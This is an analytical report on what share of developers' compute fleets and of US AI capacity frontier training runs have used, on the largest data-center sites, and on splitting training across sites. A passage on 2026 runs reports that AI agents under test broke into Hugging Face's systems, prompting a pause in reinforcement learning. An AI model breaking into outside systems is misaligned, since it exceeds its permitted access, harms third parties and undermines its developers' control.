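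This is an average for the year, and the hypothetical developer reached 80% for six months with the same annual split. To do the same, OpenAI would have had to serve users with a small part of its fleet for months, then give them nearly all of it.

### What counts as training

Since 2024, reinforcement learning has made the line between training and inference less clear. In this stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model runs inference to make these attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes this inference from the inference that answers users after deployment.

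Reinforcement learning also uses less of each chip's peak speed than pre-training does. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of calculations takes twice as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning. A run with a long reinforcement learning stage therefore needs more chips, or more weeks, than a run that does the same number of calculations mostly in pre-training.

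Reinforcement learning makes front-loading less abrupt. Pre-training needs a large linked cluster, which is the main reason to give it a new site. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task is independent of the others, so a developer can produce attempts on older chips or at other sites, and could even use the chips that serve customers when they are less busy. The run would then spread beyond the new site and could occupy more than 80% of the fleet at quiet times. But reinforcement learning also competes with customers for the chips suited to serving them.

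The bigger problem for the estimate is that the 80% has to cover experiments as well as the final run. The final run is the smaller part of the spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Even if each took half, as they roughly did in the three-way split of AI power in 2025, a company that gave 80% of its fleet to training would use 40% for the final run. If the company had a third of the country's capacity, its run would use 13% of the national total, not 26%.

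Developers could reduce this loss by pausing experiments during the run, as the hypothetical developer did, but their researchers would then be unable to test anything for months while competitors carried on.

Even a cluster built for training doesn't always go to one run. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train its frontier models there. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. That is about a third of the cluster and an eighth of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2024.

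### Colossus and Grok 3

The clearest case of front-loading is xAI, which had a new site and very few users. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. It tried to work with Oracle on Grok 3, but decided to buy its own chips because that would be quicker, according to Epoch AI. Grok 3's training therefore could not start until xAI had built Colossus.

Colossus opened over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) described it as designed to train Grok, which was then available only to paying subscribers of X. In January 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok 3 had finished pre-training with ten times the compute of Grok 2. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that the pre-training had taken place on Colossus. At the February launch, xAI's researchers put the increase at 10 to 15 times, according to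 SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

Training Grok 3 reportedly took about 200 million GPU-hours, according to R&D World. On 100,000 chips, that is 2,000 hours, or 83 days, well within the four months between the opening and Musk's announcement. The second 100,000 chips came too late to contribute much of that computation.

Epoch AI thinks xAI had between 20,000 and 60,000 H100e outside Colossus at the end of 2024, most likely about 34,000. If it had as many in September and the run used all of Colossus, the run's peak share of xAI's fleet was about 75%, with a range of 63% to 83%. This is close to the estimate's 80%. By the end of December, when part of the second phase was probably running, the fleet had grown to about 203,000 H100e, and the same 100,000 chips were only about half of it.

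xAI was unusually well placed to use most of its fleet for one run. The new site was five times as large as the cluster that had trained its previous model, and Epoch AI presumes that xAI spent less on inference than on research and training that year. It had few users, so it gave up little revenue by keeping them on other machines. xAI was also a small part of the industry. The world had about 4 million H100e in mid-2024, perhaps half to three quarters of it in the United States, so a run on three quarters of xAI's fleet used no more than 3% to 5% of American capacity.

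After Grok 3 was ready, xAI doubled the size of Colossus and kept training there instead of turning it over to users, which fits the pattern less well. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released later in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, enough to keep 200,000 H100s busy for about 51 days. Colossus 1 did move mainly to inference about 20 months after it opened, when SpaceX leased it to Anthropic, but it then served another company's users.

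SpaceX's larger second site, Colossus 2, also seems to be going to training first. SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that it would give xAI more data center capacity for a single training cluster than Meta's laboratory or Anthropic had, and that xAI would be training large models there early in 2026.

### When customers are waiting

Anthropic was in nearly the opposite position in 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Its spending on computing was due to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Customers were already hitting usage limits, so using any new site for training first would have made some of them wait longer.

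By a rough estimate, using a 1 GW site for a six-month training run instead of inference gives up more than $6 billion in sales, provided customers are waiting to use it. This is based on Anthropic's capacity and revenue. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, if OpenAI's memo was right, and spent most of its computing budget that year on research and training. Inference therefore had at most about 0.7 GW, which earned revenue at a rate of $9 billion a year, or at least $13 billion per gigawatt. The developer pays for the chips in either case, so most of the lost sales are a direct loss.

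The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. So a company with spare chips could now earn more by renting them out than by training a model that might not sell.

Anthropic kept training while serving its customers, and according to its stock-market filing, most of its computing still went to research and development. This was partly because it could rent more capacity for inference, as it did at Colossus, and keep its own large clusters for training runs. A developer can do this only while others have capacity to sell, and the rented chips then count as part of its fleet. If Anthropic's users take up half of the enlarged fleet, a run can use at most the other half, minus whatever continuing experiments use.

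## How much of a developer's computing has gone into one run

The 2024 estimate assumes that the leading company can put 80% of its fleet into one training run. OpenAI's final training runs accounted for only about 7% of its spending on computing in 2024. The largest, for GPT-4.5, probably used between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chips and a few percent of American AI capacity while it was under way.

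### What developers spend on final runs

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion on inference. The rest, about $5 billion, went to R&D, but that figure depends on a guess about accounting. The $1 billion reported for research was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so its R&D total includes $2 billion for research.

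Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately, model by model. It took the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a model usually comes out some months after its training. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. For the others, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, it started from the number of calculations each model needed:

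*cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × fraction of peak reached × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The total came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. Most of it went to GPT-4.5, which cost an estimated $390 million, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges (63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour).

Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared each company's spending with the cost of the models it released one quarter later. The dollar figures for final runs below come from simple multiplication.

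| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's share depends on the guess about research costs. Taking the $1 billion at face value raises it to 12%, and spreading the cost over four years lowers it to 7%. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its R&D figure covers only fees to outside computing services, not the machines it owns or leases.

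MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Epoch AI estimated that training it cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Epoch AI regards this as a lower bound because it removed the video models from the cost of final runs but could not remove their experiments from the R&D total.

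Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain partly because it depends on an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Each round of the simulation applied the same price to every model, so a wrong price shifts the whole total. The main text assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, but the appendix assumes 1% to 10%, which would more than double the cost of that stage.

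A dollar spent on a final run buys more calculations than one spent on experiments, because failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments. OpenAI's final runs therefore probably did more than 9.6% of its R&D calculations. But spending is the better guide to the share of data center capacity used, because an idle chip still takes up capacity.

A developer behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has already worked, and so should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this idea. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, the developers with the most chips use the smallest fraction of them for final runs.

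Anthropic's stock-market filing gives newer figures, but it doesn't separate training from research or give the share used for final training runs. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. If final runs took 10% to 23% of Anthropic's R&D compute, as they did at the other three companies, they took 6% to 15% of its total computing spending.

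### From a year's bill to a share of the fleet

A run that lasts four months can fill much of a fleet and still be a small part of the year's bill, because the bill also covers the other eight months. The two shares are related as follows:

*peak share = share of the year's computing × (12 ÷ length of the run in months) × (average fleet over the year ÷ fleet during the run)*

If a developer's fleet stays the same size all year and a four-month run takes 60% of it, the run uses 20% of the year's computing. If the developer uses half its computing for R&D, the run takes 40% of its R&D computing. A run early in a year of fast growth takes a smaller share of the year's total. If the fleet during the run was only two thirds of its yearly average, the same 60% comes to 13% of the year's computing.

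OpenAI's 9.6% also combines the final runs of several models, so it is even less useful for estimating how much of the fleet any one of them occupied. That estimate requires the size of the particular cluster and the size of the fleet at the time.

### GPT-4.5

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, probably from May to September 2024. It used satellite images and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and it put the run at 90 to 165 days.

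OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. There is no published figure for the middle of the year. If the fleet grew by the same percentage every month, it had about 200,000 H100e at the end of June, and GPT-4.5's peak share of the fleet was 20% to 50%. Epoch AI did not make this interpolation. If the fleet instead grew by the same number of H100e every month, it had 245,000 and the share was 16% to 41%.

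The share also fell during the run. Under the percentage-growth assumption, OpenAI had about 160,000 H100e at the start of May and 278,000 at the end of September. A cluster that stayed at 63,000 chips would have fallen from 39% of the fleet to 23%.

Other evidence points to a larger fleet. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates from OpenAI's reported costs that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024, which would make the share 16% to 40%. By Epoch AI's own spending figures, GPT-4.5's $390 million run was a little under 6% of OpenAI's computing bill. Since the run lasted a third of a year, the formula gives a peak share of about 17%. At $2.12 an hour, the bill would have rented 366,000 H100s all year, nearly as many as OpenAI had in December, so OpenAI may have paid more per hour or the bill may have included other computing services. Still,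 the lower half of the 20% to 50% range looks more likely than the upper half.

GPT-4.5 used a much smaller fraction of the country's capacity. Epoch AI counted about 4 million H100e worldwide in mid-2024. Interpolating in the same way between Dean's figures of 4 million at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million at the end of 2024 gives about 5.8 million. The cluster was therefore roughly 1% to 2% of the world's capacity. If half to three quarters of that capacity was in the United States, the cluster was 1% to 5% of the American total, at most a fifth of the 26% ceiling.

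Most of the gap comes from the size of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI had about 5% to 10% of American capacity, while the 2024 estimate put the leading company's share at 33%, three to seven times as much. The peak share was also lower than the assumed 80%, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

### Why GPT-5 used less

Each earlier GPT release had used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 calculations for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On H100s running at a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed, that would take about 1.1 billion chip-hours, or four months on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computing than it used for GPT-4.5.

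The main reason was a change in training method, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behavior. New techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimated that developers could cut pre-training computing to about a tenth without losing performance.

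In an illustration by Epoch AI with round numbers, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would produce a model about as good. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less in reality than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 for a bigger run. Epoch AI gives two reasons why it didn't. First, scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training data, which OpenAI would have needed time to design and collect. Second, OpenAI had little time. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch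 AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw its coding as "a big disaster".

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute kept growing while its flagship training run shrank. Epoch AI estimated that spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025 (about $8 billion based on the reported figures). Experiments probably accounted for most of the increase.

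Epoch AI's analysis doesn't give a cluster size or length for GPT-5's training run, so the run's peak share of OpenAI's fleet is unknown. It was probably lower than GPT-4.5's, because the fleet more than quadrupled in 2025. Even a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the top of the range for GPT-4.5, would have been 26% of the fleet at the start of 2025 and about 12% by the middle of the year.

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be a temporary exception to the growth in training compute. Post-training compute was growing much faster than pre-training compute, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Once post-training made up most of a run's compute, tripling it would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run. Developers would then run out of gains that required little extra compute, and total training compute would start rising again.

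### Runs in 2026

OpenAI's largest training run so far produced GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The company said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells.

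At 2.53 H100e per chip, 100,000 GB200s are about 250,000 H100e and need about 210 MW of IT power. This computing was 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI has not said when the run took place. If its fleet kept quadrupling each year, it had about 3.5 million H100e by mid-2026, and Astra's cluster was 7% of that. These are minimum figures because OpenAI said "more than" 100,000.

The table compares Astra with three earlier runs. The shares of US capacity are rough estimates that assume the US has between half and three quarters of the world's AI chips.

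| Run | Cluster (H100e) | Developer's fleet (H100e) | Peak share | Share of US capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 2024 | 40,000 to 100,000 | about 200,000 | 20% to 50% | 1% to 5% |
| Grok 3, 2024 | 100,000 | about 134,000 | about 75% | 3% to 5% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | 32,000 | at least 248,000 | 13% or less | about 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | at least 250,000 | 1.7 to 3.5 million | 7% to 15% or more | 1% to 4% or more |

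Astra's cluster had about four times the computing speed of GPT-4.5's, taking the middle of the range for the earlier run, while OpenAI's fleet became 9 to 17 times as large. To use the same share of the fleet as GPT-4.5's cluster, Astra's would have needed at least 550,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a run has to cost three or four times as much as the previous year's to make up the same share of its developer's compute spending.

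The 100,000 GPUs may not include all the chips that Astra's training used. OpenAI said this was the first time that other models had played a significant part in supervising training, and those models needed chips too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used to monitor its models at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* says that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, was also trained at the Stargate site, on GB200 systems.

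OpenAI planned a still larger run in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. On August 18 it wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on August 28 and that the larger runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not disclose the run's chip count, power draw or length, so the run's share of the fleet is unknown.

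Little is known about other developers' runs that year, and Epoch AI notes that data on the training compute of closed models have been limited since early 2025. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes shows that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 while Anthropic rented part of the site, so either the run did not need the whole site or SpaceX was willing to give up part of it.

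### What developers chose and what they could have done

Developers might have used less computing for these runs than they could have. OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller when it had more chips than ever, because a cheaper method worked and its rivals were moving quickly. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run for safety reasons. Meta used only about a third of a 100,000-chip cluster for its largest disclosed run of 2025. xAI put about three quarters of its fleet into Grok 3, so a developer can use that much for one run when it has a new site and few users. If so, the 26% ceiling could be right even though nobody has come near it.

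But a shortage of computing can lead to that choice. Epoch AI argued that scaling GPT-5 further would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the time or computing for. If so, OpenAI could not have moved computing from the experiments to the final run, because the run depended on them. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI cancelled its video generator, Sora, because it was so short of computing. Anthropic said in its filing that its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. Either company would have to give up something valuable to put 80% of its fleet into a run.

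Low shares could also persist when chips are plentiful. Dean expects the leading company's computing to grow about fortyfold by the end of 2027, but he expects training runs to use only about 20% of it, with 35% going to experiments and another 20% to generating training data. This forecast assumes AI takes over much of the research, and Dean says it depends far more on that scenario than his estimates of chip production do. A developer with a huge fleet might keep its final run small if extra experiments would improve the next model more than extra chips in the run.

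Knowing how much of the largest linked cluster each run used would help explain the run's size. A run that fills the cluster may be as large as the hardware allows, while one that leaves most of it for other work is smaller by choice or because the software cannot yet handle more chips. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster and assumed the run used all of it, so the estimate doesn't show which case applies.

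Monthly records of how a developer divided its chips would be more useful than annual accounts. If experiments and inference shrank when a large run began and recovered when it ended, the developer was already moving as much capacity as it thought it could spare. If they did not change, it may have had room for a larger run. OpenAI's pause in 2026 was a natural test of how easily chips can move between uses, but the company did not say how the chips reserved for its largest run were used before August 28.

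Prices could also help show whether a training run was limited by the chips a developer already had. Anthropic buys short-term computing, which usually costs more per unit, when customer demand exceeds its supply. A developer paying that premium to enlarge a training run would be good evidence of such a limit.

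## Whether capacity at many sites can serve one run

A developer's chips are usually spread over many sites, but the 2024 estimate treats them as a single pool. Chips in different states can work on the same run only if they exchange results fast enough to stay synchronized. A run at the 26% ceiling would need multiple sites, because the largest site probably has less than a tenth of US AI capacity.

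### The largest single sites

In 2024, Epoch AI expected one campus to supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030. It doubted that a run confined to one area could get more than 10 GW, because it expected all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub, to have about that much by then.

Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, with a 90% interval of 8 to 13 months. The last five rows are its forecasts from September 2026.

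| Date | Site | Owner | User | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | Google DeepMind | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX (then xAI) | xAI, later Anthropic | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 910 MW |
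| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 | Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW |

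Colossus 2 was still the largest AI data center by power capacity in September. By early November, New Carlisle had passed it at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's list of 99 sites, another version of the database, puts Colossus 2 ahead at 1,246 MW. The order matters little, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

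The three sites due in 2028 have about half the power that the ten-month trend predicts. Epoch AI fitted one line to the past records and another to the forecasts, and the forecast line grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it has only five forecasts. At that rate, the 2,263 MW of May 2028 would become about 4.4 GW at the start of 2030, or a little over 5 GW with cooling and losses, which is roughly the top of the 2024 range.

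Many planned sites never reach their planned size. Uptime Institute expects companies to use only about a quarter of the power in proposals for data centers above 100 MW (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). Epoch AI's forecasts should be more reliable than these proposals, because Epoch counts a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

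### The largest site's share of US capacity

At the end of 2025, the US had 7 to 13 GW of AI capacity, measured in IT power. New Carlisle's 626 MW was 5% to 9% of that. If US capacity has doubled each year, it was 13 to 25 GW by November 2026, and Colossus 2 was also 5% to 9% of the total, even using the higher figure for its capacity.

New Carlisle's share of US capacity is smaller if the world total comes from Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, multiplying the chips' power ratings by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. New Carlisle's power has to be raised by a fifth to be comparable. If half to three quarters of the 30 GW was in the US, New Carlisle then had 3% to 5% of the US total. Many of the chips were not yet running, so this probably understates its share.

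The US share of the world total is still the least reliable number here. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the US in May 2025, which would favour the lower estimates of one developer's share. That figure may come from the supercomputer dataset, which gives a similar 75% and probably overstates the US share.

By any of these figures, a run using 26% of the country's capacity would not fit at one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that 13 large US data centers held 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. That is 20% to 30% of American capacity, so one developer would have needed nearly all 13 sites for such a run, and they belonged to several rival companies.

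A site can also contain several clusters. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. Several customers may share a site, as they do at Colossus 2.

Runs so far have been small enough to fit at one site. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, puts the largest run in Epoch AI's model database as of August 2026 at just over 100 MW, about a ninth of Colossus 2's 946 MW. That figure predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, whose chips needed at least 210 MW.

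Astra's training run may nevertheless have used all the capacity at its site. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e, the minimum size of Astra's cluster, from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and 510,000 by late May. If OpenAI started the run in early 2026, it probably used every chip at Abilene, and a larger run would have had to wait for more buildings or use a second site as well. Epoch AI's dates can be off by six months, so this is only a possibility.

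### How sites work on one run

A developer can split a run among sites by dividing up the training data. This method, called data parallelism, works as follows:

1. Each site holds a full copy of the model.
2. The developer divides a batch of training data among the sites in proportion to their computing speed.
3. Each site calculates the gradient for its portion, which is the direction in which to adjust every parameter.
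4. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
5. Every site makes the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

Developers also divide the model itself among chips, giving them different layers or different parts of one calculation. They keep this work within one site because the chips have to exchange data many times per batch. Sites need to exchange gradients only once per batch, though a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters.

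The exchange takes time for two reasons:

*exchange time = delay across the network + size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth*

The delay between sites depends on distance because light in a fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and no equipment can improve on that. The developer can increase bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, by buying more fibers and switches.

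Larger batches mean fewer exchanges between sites. But beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the model learns little more from adding data to a batch, so the developer would use much more computing for the same progress. How far one run can spread across sites therefore depends on batch size as well as on the network.

### The 2024 calculation

Epoch AI estimated how much the delay between sites would limit a run, using a pessimistic case in which an 11,000 km fiber ring joins the major US data centers. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the ring, and combining the gradients takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore make at most about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the largest size GPT-4 is thought to have used, the delay would limit the run to about 6 × 10^31 calculations, 300 times the size of the run that the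 trend implies for 2030.

Bandwidth was a tighter limit. A leading switch of the time carried 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) a second. A model with 16 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, would need to send 256 terabits per update because each number is sent twice, which would take about 5 seconds. A 300-day run with one such switch on each link could reach only 3 × 10^28 calculations, about a seventh of the trend projection for 2030.

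Epoch AI's assumptions lead to a simple rule for the largest run that a network can support, leaving out the delay:

*calculations = 0.375 × batch size × bandwidth × length of run*

The batch size is in tokens, the bandwidth in bits per second and the length in seconds. The 0.375 comes from the 16 bits sent per parameter and two standard rules of thumb: 20 training tokens per parameter, and six calculations per parameter per token. The size of the run rises in proportion to bandwidth, so the trend run of 2 × 10^29 calculations needs about 340 terabits a second, or seven of the 2024 switches.

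Epoch AI thought each link could have 8 to 32 switches, based on Google's existing networks. It expected a single switch to carry 380 to 850 terabits a second by 2030. Its final estimate was 4 to 20 petabits (4,000 to 20,000 terabits) a second between neighbouring sites. At that rate, the same 16-trillion-parameter exchange would take 13 to 64 milliseconds, plus the delay.

That bandwidth would allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 calculations, while the available power would allow 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30. Power is therefore the tighter limit in most cases, but the ranges overlap, so the network could still limit a developer with plenty of power and poor links.

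The calculation generously assumes that the exchange can take the entire 300 days, which is possible only if the chips keep computing while the gradients travel. If the exchange could take no more than 5% of the run, the trend run would need about 7 petabits a second, before allowing for delay. This is within Epoch AI's range for 2030 but above its low end.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* used the 5% standard to examine a hypothetical 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites.

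The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs and perform 5 × 10^28 calculations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as it took to train Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed pre-training only, because that is the hardest kind of training to spread across sites.

Whether many sites can serve one run depends on the critical batch size. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from research in which it grew with roughly the square root of the training data. At that batch size, the run would make 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds, so each exchange between sites could take up to about a quarter of a second. The delay around the network is 24 milliseconds. With 6 petabits a second on each link, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most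 five days to the run.

Nobody has publicly tested batches that large at this scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million tokens to train its V3 model. With batches of that size, the 23 sites would have to make about 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds. The exchange would lengthen the run by up to 80%. The delay alone would add 9%, so extra fiber could not bring the total increase below 5%. The increase would be smaller if the chips could compute during the exchange.

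The network would be cheap if the batches worked. Epoch AI estimated that the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers and a far smaller share with the chips included. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits a second.

Splitting a run across sites adds complications beyond cost and speed. More links mean more places for the run to fail, and the software that saves progress and schedules work becomes more complicated. The company needs building permits from many local governments and more permits for fiber that crosses state lines. A new training method might also need more communication, which would favor a single campus. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they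 have to, probably for runs above 10 GW.

### What developers have done

Google was the first large developer known to have trained a leading model this way. It trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across multiple data centers, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. According to Epoch AI, Google divided the batches for Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. Epoch AI also wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind had trained models across more than one campus.

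Google has a strong reason to train across sites, because its capacity is unusually spread out. At the end of 2025 its largest tracked site, in New Albany, Ohio, had about 210,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly an eighth of DeepMind's fleet. New Albany and the nearby sites in Columbus and Lancaster together had about 440,000 H100e, nearly as many as New Carlisle, the largest single site at the time. The three Ohio sites are tens of kilometers apart, so the network delay between them is well under a millisecond.

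OpenAI's case is less clear. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5 as a run that OpenAI coordinated across many sites, in contrast to Grok 3, which xAI trained in one place. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 trained at Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI estimates that Goodyear had 40 MW of IT power until January 2025, enough for about 28,000 H100s, while its range for the run starts at 40,000. OpenAI may therefore have used Goodyear along with other sites, which would reconcile the two accounts. Or Goodyear may have expanded earlier than the data show, since the 81 MW it had by January would have powered about 56,000 H100s.

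The longest distance with a published figure is 1,000 km. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers that far apart in a May 2025 test. The model was about 200 times smaller than the one in the 23-site calculation, so its gradients were far easier to move.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building for long distances, and says its network will allow large-scale training across several of its cloud regions. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, said the company signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is over 20 times the $410 million network cost in Epoch AI's hypothetical case. Microsoft may be buying much more than one training network needs, but the gap still makes Epoch AI's figure look optimistic.

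Linking Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, could give one run slightly more computing power than the largest single site. By mid-2026, Atlanta had about 740,000 H100e and Wisconsin 450,000, according to Epoch AI, for a total of 1.19 million. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, then the largest single site by computing speed, to have 1.1 million in July. Microsoft and OpenAI both use the Fairwater sites, but neither has published the size of any run that used both. By the end of 2025, Google and others were also building linked sites at gigawatt scale, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

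No publicly documented training run has been both large and spread across distant sites. Google has not given the distances between sites in its Gemini runs, and Nvidia's test covered a known distance but used a model far smaller than the leading ones. No developer has published how much time its sites spent waiting for each other, which would be the most direct evidence of whether Epoch AI's 5% is realistic. Short distances don't guarantee success either, since SpaceX reportedly had delays passing data between Colossus 1 and its other data centers.

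### Landlords, chips and customers

Fiber can be laid in a year or two, but some of a developer's capacity would be hard to use in one run no matter how good the network is. The table lists the main tracked sites that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026, based on older and newer estimates from Epoch AI. Some figures are forecasts from June.

| Developer | Site | Owner | H100e at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
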